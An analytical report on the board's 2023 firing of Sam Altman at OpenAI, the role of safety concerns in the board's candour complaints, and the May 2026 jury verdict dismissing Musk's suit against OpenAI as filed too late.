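Altman had a point, since directors who did not trust a chief executive would not normally invite him back within a day. He was already making this argument in texts to Murati that weekend, asking why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". She replied that the board wanted a new chief executive in place that night. But employees and investors were in revolt by then, and the directors may have been looking for a way out of the crisis without having changed their minds about him.

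### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after deliberating for less than two hours. WMOT (2026) reported that all nine jurors found he had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory finding and dismissed the case. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit to sue was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

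So the verdict did not settle the charge that Altman had lacked candour. Even a ruling on the merits might have left it open, because the case was about what OpenAI owed to Musk and its charitable mission. The jurors heard about the firing mainly as evidence of Altman's character and of how OpenAI was run.

Capoot covered the trial for CNBC, including jury selection in an article of 27 April 2026. Three days later, Capoot and Lora Kolodny reported in live updates that lawyers had questioned the head of Musk's family office about restrictions on his donations. They also reported that, during a discussion of what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could say as a witness, the judge ruled that AI's threat to human survival was outside the scope of the trial.

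On 11 May Jordan Novet and Capoot reported Nadella's testimony that Musk had never raised concerns with him about Microsoft's investment. People Matters, relaying CNBC's coverage, adds that Nadella testified for several hours and also answered questions about the "chaotic" leadership crisis of 2023. If the detail about those questions came from Novet and Capoot's article, Capoot did return to the firing, though again through Nadella. No known article by Capoot is devoted to what Murati, Toner or Sutskever said about the board's reasons.

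### Whether safety was a reason

Lightcap, Shear, WilmerHale's lawyers and Murati all said in some form that safety was not the cause. Lightcap and Shear were relaying what the directors had told them, while Murati was describing her own complaints, not the directors'. Their statements and the review are good evidence that the directors fired Altman for reasons other than a belief that a particular product was too dangerous or that OpenAI was moving too fast. Nobody who voted for the firing has testified that a single safety emergency caused it, and nobody has confirmed that the alleged letter about a threatening discovery influenced the decision.

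The evidence is weak for the separate claim that safety had nothing to do with the candour charge. Toner said that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes, and Hagey's account of the GPT-4 approvals gives a specific case. Murati described under oath a similar false statement, though it was made to her and not to the board. She had passed Sutskever a lot of material, so the directors may have known about that statement when they voted, but her published testimony does not establish that they did.

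The two readings are compatible. A director who hears that a committee has approved three changes, and then discovers that it approved only one, can conclude that she cannot rely on the chief executive to keep her informed, even if she doesn't believe the other two were unsafe. The board's two statements in November 2023 fit this well, since both complained that Altman had made it harder to supervise the company.

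It is harder to say how much weight the safety incidents carried. The directors were also concerned about the startup fund, the lobbying against a director and the managers' complaints about chaos, and none of these concerns depended on a view about AI risk. Toner has described a pattern, but she has not said whether the directors would have acted without the safety incidents.
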